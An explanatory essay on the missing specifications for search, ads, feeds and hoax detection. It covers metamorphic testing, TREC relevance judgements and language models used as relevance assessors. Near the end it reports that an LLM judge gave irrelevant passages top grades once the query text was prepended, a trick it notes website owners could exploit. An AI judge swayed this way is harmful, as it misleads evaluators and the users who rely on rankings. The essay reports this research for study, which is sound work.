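# Specifying correct outcomes for search ranking, ad placement, social media feeds and hoax detection

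## What a specification is and why these systems lack one

Search engines, advertising systems, social media feeds and hoax detectors are programs that choose, order or label items for people to see. Engineers have to test them, and regulators and courts sometimes have to judge them. Both tasks are difficult because nobody has written down, completely and precisely, what these programs should output.

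Most software is easier to specify than these systems. For example, the output of a program that sorts numbers is correct if it contains exactly the same items as the input and no item is smaller than the one before it. These two conditions determine the correct output for every list. For the list 5, 3, 5, the correct output is 3, 5, 5. The output 3, 5 is in order but is missing an item, and 5, 3, 5 has all the items but in the wrong order. A tester can check both conditions without knowing how the program works.

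A news feed orders the posts a user could see. Some requirements are easy to state, such as showing no post twice and showing nothing from an account the user has blocked. But if 500 posts are eligible and the screen holds ten, there are about 9 × 10^26 ways to fill it while meeting both requirements. Nobody can state the further requirements that would identify the right one, or even a short list of acceptable ones.

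A *specification* is a statement of the properties a system's outputs must have, precise enough to check. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an article by computer scientists and legal scholars on holding automated decisions to legal standards, defines a program's specification as the *invariants* it should have. An invariant is a fact about a program's behaviour that stays true whatever its input or internal state. A *partial specification* is a checkable property that every correct output must have but that isn't enough to identify the correct output. For a social media feed, "no post appears twice" is a partial specification. "Posts appear in order" is also only partial, because an empty list satisfies it.

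Programmers typically define a bug as any departure from the specification, as Kroll and colleagues point out. Without a specification, it is hard even to classify a complaint that the feed showed the wrong post. The code is a rigid and exact description of what the program does, while laws and public policies are imprecise, often on purpose. Someone who reads the code can learn how the feed orders posts and still have no standard for judging that order.

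### Judging an output

To test a program, you pick an input and decide whether the output is right. A *test oracle* is any procedure for making that decision. For the sorting program, it could be a few lines of code that check the two properties, a second sorting program that everybody trusts, or a person checking a short list by hand. When no usable oracle exists, testers face the *oracle problem*. They can run the program on millions of inputs and learn little beyond whether it crashes.

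In her classic paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning no way to tell whether its output is correct, or if working out the correct output is too hard in practice. Some such programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows, and others produce more output than anyone could check. Weyuker also included cases where the tester has the wrong oracle because they misunderstood what the program should do. A search engine is non-testable for the first two reasons, because the person searching does not know which page holds the answer and the engine ranks far more pages than anyone will read.

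One of Weyuker's remedies was to have a second team write the program independently and compare the results. This works well when a right answer exists but is unknown. The trillionth digit of pi has one correct value, and agreement between two independently written programs is good evidence that they have found it. But two search engines that order the same pages differently may both be doing their job, and if they agree they may share a fault. Ranking has a more basic problem than Weyuker's typical case because a feed has no specification for an oracle to apply, while the digit of pi has an exact specification and lacks only a convenient oracle. Some partial checks are still possible, including metamorphic relations, which compare the outputs for two related inputs without anyone knowing the correct output for either.

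Mathematical proof cannot make up for a missing specification, because a verifier can only check a property that someone has stated. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists what formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier then answers yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no.

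### Why nobody has written the specification

These systems lack a specification for three separate reasons: the task is too complex to write down, people disagree about the right answer, and correctness depends on effects that appear only after people see the output. These reasons usually occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because more engineering effort helps with some more than others.

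*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a fully formal specification as a program that takes any candidate program and returns whether it complies. The complexity of a task is then the length of the shortest such program, a measure due to Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov. Taken literally, this definition is too strict even for sorting, because Rice's theorem rules out any program that answers such questions correctly about every program. A program that checks individual outputs is workable, and for sorting it takes a few lines. The paper reports a conjecture that many tasks cannot be formally described in fewer than a million lines. This may remain a conjecture, since no general method computes the length of the shortest program. The paper's examples are the European Union's AI Act, which runs to 144 pages and is still far from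 formal, and the very long documents that define the languages of the web.

The best search result depends on who is searching and when. A chemistry student and an astronomer who both type "mercury" need different pages, and the best page for "election results" can change by the hour. A written specification for search would need a clause for each of these cases, and for queries that nobody has typed yet.

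Some tasks lack a specification because people disagree about the correct outcome. Suppose a post quotes a real crime figure but omits that the figure has since halved, inviting a false conclusion. One reader wants a hoax detector to flag it, while another thinks a warning on a true statement is an abuse. Both understand the case, so more detailed rules would only adopt one reader's view without resolving the disagreement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues include content moderation and content recommendation among such tasks. They add that nobody knows how preferences over specifications are distributed in the population, and that people may not know their own, so settling on one specification now may be premature.

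**Later effects.** El-Mhamdi and colleagues name only complexity and disagreement as limits, but an example elsewhere in their paper points to another. A recommendation algorithm can threaten democracies merely by suggesting content, if people act on the hate speech it amplifies. Whether the suggestion was good depends on what people then do. Advertising provides a better documented case. Kroll and colleagues cite a finding that Google showed ads for arrest records much more often on searches for names associated with Black people than on searches for names associated with white people. They say the likely reason is that users clicked these ads more often for the former names, and the system, built to maximise clicks, learned from this. If so, an inspection before launch would not have found the fault, because users' responses produced it.

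Search rankings can change in the same way. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in a draft of *Accountable Algorithms*, describe a search engine whose software swaps the first two links for a query when users click the second more often. If a system updates itself after every query, any published copy of its rule is out of date as soon as it appears.

A feed built for a single person would remove disagreement between people, but its correct outcomes would still be hard to specify. The rules for what interests us are too complex for most of us to list, and some effects appear late, so the person might discover only after a month that the feed had been making them miserable.

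### Specify more, or review afterwards

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want systems to be better specified, and they think this requires specialised systems. They count a system as general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, and as specialised if it offers a few well-specified services, however large it is internally. Engineers can test a specialised module, attack it and sometimes prove it correct without touching the rest of the system. Their model case is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. It does one thing, researchers have studied it for decades, and virtually all complex software now relies on it. A narrow module also needs few permissions, so a flaw in it does limited damage. Large general models have more parameters and more varied training data, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues link both to weaker security.

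This argument is persuasive for fingerprints but much less so for feeds. A program that only recommends content is specialised by their definition, yet they also list content recommendation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. So specialisation may be necessary for a specification, but it is clearly not enough.

For the remaining cases, one proposal is to specify the governance, meaning who may change the goal and by what procedure. Democracies do something similar with criminal punishment. No society has a specification of the correct sentence, so they write constitutions that fix how the law may change, rather than leave the choice to an all-powerful judge. A software example is WeBuildAI, a system for choosing who receives food donations. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the organising charity all get some voting power, and each can either let the software learn a model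 of their preferences or write one by hand. An auditor can check that the votes were counted properly, even though nobody can check that the right people got the food. Somebody still has to decide who votes and how much each vote weighs. That looks manageable for a charity, but for a feed with users in a hundred countries, it may be as hard to agree on as the ranking itself.

Kroll and colleagues think computer scientists should not wait for a complete specification, at least where legal and social standards are at stake, because no one will remove all the ambiguities for them. Legislators often leave a statute vague because a detailed version could not win a majority. They may also be unable to foresee the situations it will cover, or may want to see which approach works. Courts then fill in the details one dispute at a time, with the facts in front of them, and can be specific in ways that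 drafters rarely can. On this view, questions of fairness should always stay open to later review, and engineers should build systems that a reviewer can examine, for instance by proving that the same announced rules governed every case (procedural regularity). In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim replies that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code, so constraints fixed in advance cannot guarantee its absence.

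Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that later review has weaknesses too, including a legal one. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it takes such a race-conscious step. The Court did not object to designing a test for fairness beforehand. Kroll and colleagues infer that the law may bar correcting a discriminatory algorithm once the results are in, and that building nondiscrimination into the design is the safest approach.

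Vagueness also causes a problem that it did not cause when officials applied the rules by hand. Kroll and colleagues observe in the draft that a programmer ends up filling the gap, that this choice then applies to everyone, and that the programmer is unlikely to be accountable to voters or to know the policy field. They suggest that lawmakers consider putting narrow, checkable rules inside a broad standard. Such rules would be partial specifications, so their position is closer to that of El-Mhamdi and colleagues than the contrast suggests. Both groups give up on stating the right output and turn to the process. They differ mostly over timing, and the best timing depends on the kind of system. Review afterwards suits a visa lottery, which Kroll and colleagues discuss at length, because each decision has an identifiable applicant who can complain. It suits social media feeds less well, because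 the harm from a bad feed is spread thinly over millions of users, and few of them ever learn that they have grounds for complaint.

### Why machine learning does not remove the problem

Machine learning does not remove the need for a specification, though programs can learn tasks for which nobody can write down the rules, such as recognising a face in a photograph. Developers collect examples, attach the desired output to each (the *label*), and choose a *loss function*, a formula that scores how bad each error is. Training then adjusts the model until its average loss over the examples is low.

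Learning from labelled examples does help with complexity, because the examples stand in for rules that nobody could write. But the labels and the loss function are themselves a specification, and people still choose them. Consider a detector that estimates the probability p that a post is a hoax. Let a be the harm of flagging a true post and b the harm of missing a hoax. Flagging has an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and leaving the post alone has an expected harm of p × b, so flagging is better whenever p is greater than a / (a + b). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If flagging a true post is nine times as bad as missing a hoax, it is 0.9. Data about posts can't determine the ratio of a to b. Whoever sets the loss function chooses it by making a judgement about speech and harm.

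The labels also reflect judgements. When two people would label a post differently, the developer has to pick one label, take a majority or average them, and that choice affects the trained model. Testing the model on labelled posts held back from training measures how well it reproduces the labels, which now serve as the test oracle, so the score will not reveal a blind spot the labellers shared. Kroll and colleagues call the model's rules "rules learned by example", and note that nobody can verify such a rule directly because the designer never fixes it directly. Policymakers still have to say which properties the system should have.

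For some systems, Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of the learned component. It is hard to say exactly what a self-driving car's vision module should output for every image, but easy to require that the car keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This approach makes a feed harder to specify, because the whole system includes its users and the requirement becomes something like "people are better informed", which is vaguer than the question about posts.

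Developers instead optimise something they can count. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a survey of the problem for autonomous systems, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) remark that optimisation and efficiency measures often serve as the specification of machine-learning applications, in place of requirements tied to what the people affected need. Such a measure is a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly. Clicks are a proxy for the usefulness of an ad, and the arrest-record ads show how much the two can differ.

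Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Some proxies fail faster than others. Kroll and colleagues expect the worst gaming where the proxy is only loosely tied to the goal and easy to alter, as with test scores used to measure what students have learned. Annual income, used to judge whether someone can repay a loan, holds up better because it is hard to fake and closely tied to the ability to repay. Clicks look more like test scores, because a writer can double them by changing only the headline.

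## Testing search engines by consistency between queries

A tester who can't tell whether one output is correct may still know how two outputs should relate. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs relate as expected. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues.

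Their first example is a program that computes sines. Suppose it gives −0.5365 for the sine of 12. Few people could tell whether that is right. But the sine of any number x equals the sine of π − x, so the tester can also ask for the sine of π − 12. If the two answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the true value. If they match, the program may still be wrong, since a program that returned twice the sine of every number would also pass.

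The steps are the same for a search engine. The tester chooses a source query, such as "metamorphic", and transforms it into a follow-up query, such as "metamorphic testing". Every page that contains both words also contains the first, so the metamorphic relation is that the follow-up results must be a subset of the source results. The tester runs both queries and flags the pair if the relation fails. When Segura and colleagues tried this pair on Google, the first query gave about 4.2 million results and the second gave 8,380, which is consistent with the relation. A random word generator can supply the queries, which makes the whole test automatic.

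Filtering and sorting can be tested with similar relations. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (Tu and Lee, 2025) lists seven patterns and applies them to a Taiwanese university's course search. Adding a condition, such as a day of the week, must return a subset of the earlier results. Sorting by a different column must return the same items. Another pattern requires that searches for two different values of a field have no results in common. This pattern needs care because a course that meets on Monday and Wednesday should appear in the searches for both days, so correct software would violate it.

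### Google, Yahoo! and Live Search

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Automated functional testing of online search services*, tested Google, Yahoo! and Live Search, the Microsoft engine that preceded Bing. They first compared the number of results reported for related searches. A search for A AND B must not report more pages than a search for A. A search for A OR B must not report fewer, and a search for A that excludes B must not report more. They took search terms from an English dictionary, random three-character strings and a list of 1,000 popular queries. They ran 200 tests of two searches each for every combination of engine, relation and source of terms, a total of 10,800 searches. The table gives the percentage of tests that violated each relation.

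| Engine | Relation | Dictionary words | Random strings | Popular queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google | OR | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.0 |
| Google | Exclude | 4.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Live Search | AND | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Live Search | OR | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Live Search | Exclude | 37.5 | 33.0 | 14.0 |
| Yahoo! | AND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yahoo! | OR | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
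| Yahoo! | Exclude | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

Some of the failures were large. Live Search reported 11,783 results for "GLIF" but none for "GLIF" OR "5Y4W". Google reported about 59 results for "leakless dearer" and about 169 after the testers added the word "negative". The testers then went to the last page of each list to see the actual results. Of the 165 addresses Google returned for the three-word query, 119 were missing from the 58 it returned for the two-word query. Google's help page said that results would contain all the search terms, so the two-word query should also have returned those 119 pages, which were in Google's index.

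Most people look only at the first few results, so Zhou and colleagues also tested ranking. They searched for a word and collected the first 20 text files from the results. Then they searched for the same word with a filter for text files and took the top 20. A filter should only remove items, so the two lists should hold the same files in the same order. Across 120 tests for each engine and file type, the average overlap for text files was 41% on Google, 53% on Live Search and 75% on Yahoo!. For files ending in .html, it was 78%, 87% and 99%. In Google's worst case, the query "tumefied", the two lists of 20 text files had one file in common.

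Logically connected searches are common in practice. Zhou and colleagues examined three months of AOL search logs and found that 42% of users had made them, for example by searching for A and then for A AND B. These users were narrowing a search, and they would reasonably expect the second set of results to be contained in the first.

### Academic search engines

A missing search result can distort a researcher's review of the literature. In *On Applying Metamorphic Testing*, Andrade, Santos and colleagues tested the search engines for scientific papers run by ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect and Springer. They checked each of four relations 990 times on each engine.

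One relation adds the journal or conference of the first paper in the results to the query. The paper should still appear, but it was missing in 0.8% of runs on ScienceDirect, 10.5% on Springer and 29.7% on ACM. Another relation shuffles the keywords, which should make little difference. Andrade and colleagues compared the two result lists by their Jaccard coefficient, the number of shared results divided by the number of distinct results across both lists. The coefficient was 0.97 for Springer and 0.30 for ACM. For two lists of equal length, 0.30 means they share fewer than half of their results.

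IEEE upgraded its search engine partway through the study, so Andrade and colleagues tested it again. If a tester adds the title of the first result to the query, that paper should stay first. After the upgrade, the paper lost first place in 82.4% of runs, up from 15.6%, but it was missing from the results altogether in only 4.9%, down from 12.7%. Comparing versions is probably the most practical use of the method, because a developer can run the same relations before and after every update and compare the results without deciding what the perfect ranking would be.

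### What a violation proves

If the relation is a real requirement, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. Zhou and colleagues scored the pages in their filtered and unfiltered lists for qualities such as spelling, references and named authors. When Google's two lists differed, each was better about half the time.

Nor does a violation reveal its cause, which may be a fault, a deliberate design choice or an index that changed between the two queries. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate these in several ways:

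- **A changing index.** They repeated each failing pair straight away and reported only failures that recurred. They also ran the same 100 queries every hour for four weeks in 2008. Google's average overlap for HTML pages stayed between 70% and 76% throughout, which a brief update would not explain. Live Search tended to dip around midnight, presumably because of scheduled maintenance.
- **Estimated counts.** Engines often estimate the number of results on the first page and correct it on the last. The testers therefore took the lower of the two counts for the query that should return fewer pages and the higher for the other, and flagged a violation only if the relation still failed.
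- **A relevance threshold.** An engine might count only pages that score above some level of relevance, and an extra word could lift more pages over it. In that case the AND relation should fail often, but it failed in at most 1.5% of tests.
- **A different ranking for filtered searches.** Engines rank pages partly by the links pointing to them, and a filtered search might count only links from files of the same type. Text files contain no links, so this should affect them least. They had the lowest or nearly the lowest overlap on every engine.

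The last argument is weaker than the others because, among the files that appeared in both of Google's lists, text files kept their order better than other types, as we would expect if the link explanation were correct.

Personalisation is another design choice that can break a relation, because an engine may use the first query to interpret the second. A tester can send the two queries from separate sessions with no history, and then again in the opposite order. If the violation disappears in the separate sessions, personalisation is the likely cause.

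Whether a deliberate choice counts as a failure depends on what the operator promised. In *On automatic testing of web search engines*, Xiang (2015) treats an engine's online user manual as its specification. Behaviour that contradicts the manual is a failure, and Xiang classes other surprising inconsistencies as anomalies. Xiang tested Google, Baidu and two versions of Bing with more than 50 million queries over nine months. The distinction is useful, but a manual is only a partial specification. It explains what the "site" filter does but gives no rule for which page should rank first, so most complaints about ranking will remain anomalies.

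Some relations hold only for some inputs. According to *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018), these relations raise false alarms but can also expose faults that stricter relations miss. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a search engine, provided somebody reviews the flagged pairs before calling them bugs.

### Search with language models

Many newer search systems find passages in a collection of documents and have a language model write an answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) tested such a system by altering the documents while keeping the question fixed. Adding typing errors or irrelevant sentences should leave the answer unchanged. But if someone plants a statement that contradicts the original fact, the system should change its answer by following the new statement,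 pointing out the conflict or declining to answer.

The testers took 300 questions from each of five datasets and made 19 altered versions of each question, 28,500 in all. Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the alteration came before or after retrieval. Planted contradictions produced the highest rates, between 11.5% and 27.6%. In one case, the system correctly answered that a runner's main obstacle in marathon training was an ankle sprain. When the testers changed where the software split the documents into passages, without changing any words, the system instead answered that the main obstacle was fitting training around a full-time job.

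Comparing two written answers requires judgement, so for one dataset Kim and colleagues used a language model to decide whether answers meant the same thing. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the model 93% to 95% of the time. The team also checked the violations against the known correct answers. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults found, was between 0.927 and 1.000, compared with 0.570 for the best of four standard quality measures.

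That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system had answered correctly in all ten trials before any alteration. When the first answer is right and should stay the same, checking consistency is almost the same as checking correctness. In everyday use, some first answers are wrong, and a system that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. The violation rates are more informative, though they come from a single system built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Replacing that model with the stronger GPT-5.4 fixed about a third of the faults that came from altering passages after retrieval.

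### Other ways to test without an oracle

Patel and Hierons reviewed 137 papers and found five families of techniques for programs without a usable oracle. Metamorphic testing had received the most research. N-version testing is Weyuker's remedy of comparing independently written programs. Its main weakness is that separate teams can make the same mistake, so their programs give the same wrong answer. Assertions are conditions that must hold within a single run, such as no page appearing twice. They are easy to check but don't test how one query's results relate to another's. Machine-learning oracles learn what a correct output looks like from examples, which someone must first judge. Statistical hypothesis testing suits programs with random outputs. The tester runs the program many times and checks whether the results have the expected distribution.

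Metamorphic testing is appealing for search engines because it needs neither a second search engine nor a set of judged answers. How well it works depends heavily on the relations chosen. In the experiments that Patel and Hierons reviewed, it caught from 5% to 100% of the faults that researchers had planted in programs. A logically stronger relation isn't always better. In one experiment with nine relations, the weakest had the highest detection rate for 15 of 16 faults.

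### Consistent but useless

A search engine could pass every relation that Zhou and colleagues or Andrade and colleagues used and still be worthless. An engine would do this if it ignored the words in a query and always returned the same alphabetical list of pages, minus any that a file-type or site filter removes. Adding or excluding a word would never increase the number of results, reordering the keywords would change nothing, and the first result would stay first when its title is added to the query.

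A tester could catch this engine with one more relation. A search for "mercury" AND "planet" and a search for "mercury" that excludes "planet" should have no pages in common, but this engine returns the same pages for both. If its developer fixes the matching but keeps the alphabetical order, the engine will find the right pages and also pass the new relation, but it may still put the page a user needs in position 40,000.

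Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied language models that score a batch of documents for relevance to a query. The order of the documents in the prompt should not affect the scores, but it does. The ranking quality of five trained models differed by at most 0.010 on a 0-to-1 scale based on relevance judgements. Yet when the researchers shuffled the documents, the sets that scored above a cutoff overlapped by only 0.66 for the least stable model and 0.84 for the most stable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) likewise reports that putting more relevant items at the top doesn't necessarily make a recommender's rankings consistent.

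Frohmann and colleagues made their models more stable by training them on a metamorphic relation. The model scores the same documents in two different orders, and the loss function penalises any disagreement between the two sets of scores. A second term penalises distance from a target relevance score supplied by another model or an earlier copy of the same one. Without this second term, the model learns to give consistent scores that have nothing to do with relevance.

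## Scoring search results with human and machine relevance judgements

A search engine that lists its pages alphabetically can pass most consistency tests, and someone would have to read the pages to notice the problem. Evaluators therefore collect *relevance judgements*, which are assessors' grades of how well documents answer a query. The grades serve as a test oracle because a program can use them to score any ranking of the same documents. Google, for instance, pays raters to grade its results. In published research, nearly all assessors were people until about 2023, when researchers began to try language models.

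### How a test collection works

Much of this research uses data from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. TREC's method goes back to experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s. The organisers fix the documents and the queries, so that only the search systems differ. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), list five steps:

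1. The organisers release a collection of documents and a set of queries, which TREC calls topics.
2. Each team runs its search system on every topic and submits the ranked results, called a run.
3. For each topic, the organisers merge the top results of all the runs into one pool.
4. An assessor grades every document in the pool. Each topic usually has a single assessor.
5. The organisers score each run on each topic, average the scores and rank the runs.

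In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Ellen Voorhees of NIST notes that laboratory tests like this are cheap and good at diagnosing faults. They are also an abstraction, because they reduce relevance to whether a document is on the topic and don't measure whether the user was satisfied.

Pooling is necessary because nobody can read a whole collection. TREC's 2024 retrieval task used a collection of more than 113 million passages. Even the pools are large. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report that 129 systems and 50 topics in one TREC-8 task produced more than 86,000 documents to judge. The assessors needed over 700 hours, or about half a minute per document, at a cost of about $15,000.

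Documents outside the pool are assumed to be not relevant, which can penalise a new system for finding a good page that all the earlier systems missed. A talk at CLEF (2020), a European evaluation series, described a way to estimate this effect. The tester deletes the relevant documents that only one team found, scores all the runs again and sees how far that team falls. If it falls a long way, the collection will probably be unfair to future systems as well. The problem gets worse if the collection grows but the pool doesn't, because the pool fills up with pages that repeat the query's words, and good pages with different wording never get graded.

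### Turning grades into a score

TREC's recent web search tasks grade passages from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer any part of it, 2 if it contains an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and answers it.

The most common score built from such grades is *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen described in 2002. It rewards a ranking for putting high grades near the top. The evaluator divides each document's grade by a discount that grows with its position and adds up the results:

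DCG = grade₁ / log₂ 2 + grade₂ / log₂ 3 + grade₃ / log₂ 4 + …

The discounts for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. A number after the name gives the cutoff, so nDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions.

Suppose an engine returns pages A, B and C in that order, and an assessor grades them 2, 3 and 0. The DCG is 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.89. The ideal order puts B first and has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so the nDCG is 3.89 / 4.26 = 0.91. If a second assessor grades the pages 3, 1 and 2, the same ranking has a DCG of 4.63 and the ideal is 4.76, so the nDCG rises to 0.97.

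The two assessors can also disagree about which of two rankings is better. Suppose a rival engine puts B before A:

| Ranking | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| B, A, C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The rival scores higher with the first assessor's grades, and the original scores higher with the second's. The scores also depend on the choice of formula. A common variant replaces each grade g with 2^g − 1 to give more weight to the best pages, which lowers the first assessor's 0.91 to 0.83.

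### When assessors disagree

Disagreement between assessors is normal. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports a NIST study of how much it matters. For each topic, two more assessors judged a sample of documents that a first assessor had already marked as relevant or not relevant. The usual measure of agreement is *overlap*, the number of judgements that assessors have in common divided by the total number of judgements. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the overlap in Voorhees's study as 0.36.

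Voorhees then built many alternative sets of judgements by picking one of the three assessors for each topic, and ranked the search systems under each set. *Kendall's τ* measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order in both rankings, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none are. Here τ was 0.890, so only about one pair in 18 was in a different order.

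The order of the systems is stable because most disagreements have little to do with which system found the document. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. An assessor who reads a query oddly may help one system on that query, but odd readings of other queries may help its rivals, and over 50 topics these effects largely cancel.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a TREC collection from 2019, using neural search systems, four grades instead of two, and short queries with no description of what the user wanted. Eight retrieval researchers regraded documents for 43 queries, two researchers per query. Overlap fell to 0.15, though merging the four grades into two raised it to between 0.45 and 0.48. Even so, the correlation between system rankings was 0.897.

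Assessors sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of who was asking. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and graded nearly everything as not relevant. Both readings are reasonable, and it's impossible to tell from the query which is right.

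Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors as if they were search engines, by ranking the documents according to their grades and comparing that ranking with the original judgements. The assessors' averaged grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this collection. A system that scored 0.95 would match the original assessors' opinions better than other competent people do, and it might have learned those assessors' quirks. Although results were stable overall, some rankers moved a lot under the new judgements, and those built on language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most.

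These findings justify using a test collection to compare systems, because for most pairs of systems the assessors' individual differences cancel out over many queries. Calling a particular ranking correct would require the right grades for that one query, and equally qualified assessors give different grades. A test collection can therefore support the claim that one search engine is usually better than another, but it can't establish whether an engine put the wrong page first for a particular query.

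### Replacing the assessors with language models

Human grades are slow to collect. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical TREC task takes six trained assessors several weeks of full-time work. Microsoft's Bing has used language models together with expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that reproduces Bing's method, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) a query, a passage and the definitions of the four grades. The tool prompts the model to consider the intent behind the search, how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to output only a grade.

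The main evidence for UMBRELA comes from TREC 2024. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) collected 77 runs from 19 teams on 301 new queries from Bing's logs. NIST's assessors graded the pools for 27 of the queries in the traditional way, and UMBRELA graded the same pools. The two sets of grades ranked the runs in nearly the same order, with a τ of 0.890 for nDCG@20. Voorhees's human assessors had the same τ, although the collections and scoring measures differ. Upadhyay and colleagues also had people correct UMBRELA's grades, or grade only the passages that it had not discarded, and saw no obvious benefit.

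The agreement is much weaker on individual queries. Ranking the runs separately for each query gave an average τ of 0.553, which means that on average more than a fifth of the pairs of runs were reversed. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. Of the passages it graded perfectly relevant, the assessors gave 263 the same grade but graded 384 only highly relevant. On a query about what the Roman general Marius changed, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him, and the assessor graded the list 0. The assessors made strange decisions too. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent.

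Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that a high τ over all the runs is easy to get because weak systems are so different from strong ones. Researchers usually need to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the top 20 systems, τ fell to 0.51, which means the two sets of grades ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. This is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to choose between closely matched systems. It is weaker evidence that people would do better, since such systems are hard for any judge to rank and only 27 queries had human grades. Upadhyay and colleagues did not have the time or budget for a second person to grade the same queries, so there is no human figure to compare with 0.51.

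### Inflated grades

Language models distribute relevance grades differently from people, and the difference depends on the model. Mohtadi and colleagues compared two models with NIST's assessors on the TREC 2024 collection. The table shows the percentage of passages that received each grade.

| Assessor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 37.3 | 31.1 | 23.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 57.1 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
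| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o rarely gave a passage the lowest grade, but it also gave few top grades. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave 72% of the passages a grade of 2 or 3, compared with 32% for the human assessors.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found similar inflation in four other small open models tested on TREC collections from 2019 and 2020. Depending on the model and collection, 45% to 67% of the grades were higher than the human ones, and 5% to 12% were lower. The models' confidence did not help identify the mistakes. On the 2019 collection, for example, Google's Gemma gave its chosen grade an average probability of 0.989 when it wrongly classed a passage as relevant, and 0.987 when it did so correctly.

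Inflated grades are more harmful when the inflation depends on some feature of the page, because a ranker or a website owner can exploit it. If a model inflated every grade equally, this would have little effect on comparisons between systems, because all the scores would rise together. Yu and colleagues took passages that both people and models had graded as not relevant and added one sentence at the start of each. When the sentence was the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade. Mistral and Qwen, the two largest of the four models, were more resistant. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, the models seldom gave the top grade.

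### Right for the right reasons

A model can give a page the same grade as a person does and still have missed the relevant text. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested this with two collections of Wikipedia articles from 2009 and 2010, in which human assessors had highlighted all the text that answered each of 120 queries. They first asked three models whether whole articles were relevant. Llama-3.1-8B recognised at least 90% of the relevant articles, but it also accepted more than half of the non-relevant ones. It rejected only 30% of the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked highly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rejected 78% to 80% of those highly ranked articles, but it missed 39% of the relevant articles in one collection and 28% in the other.

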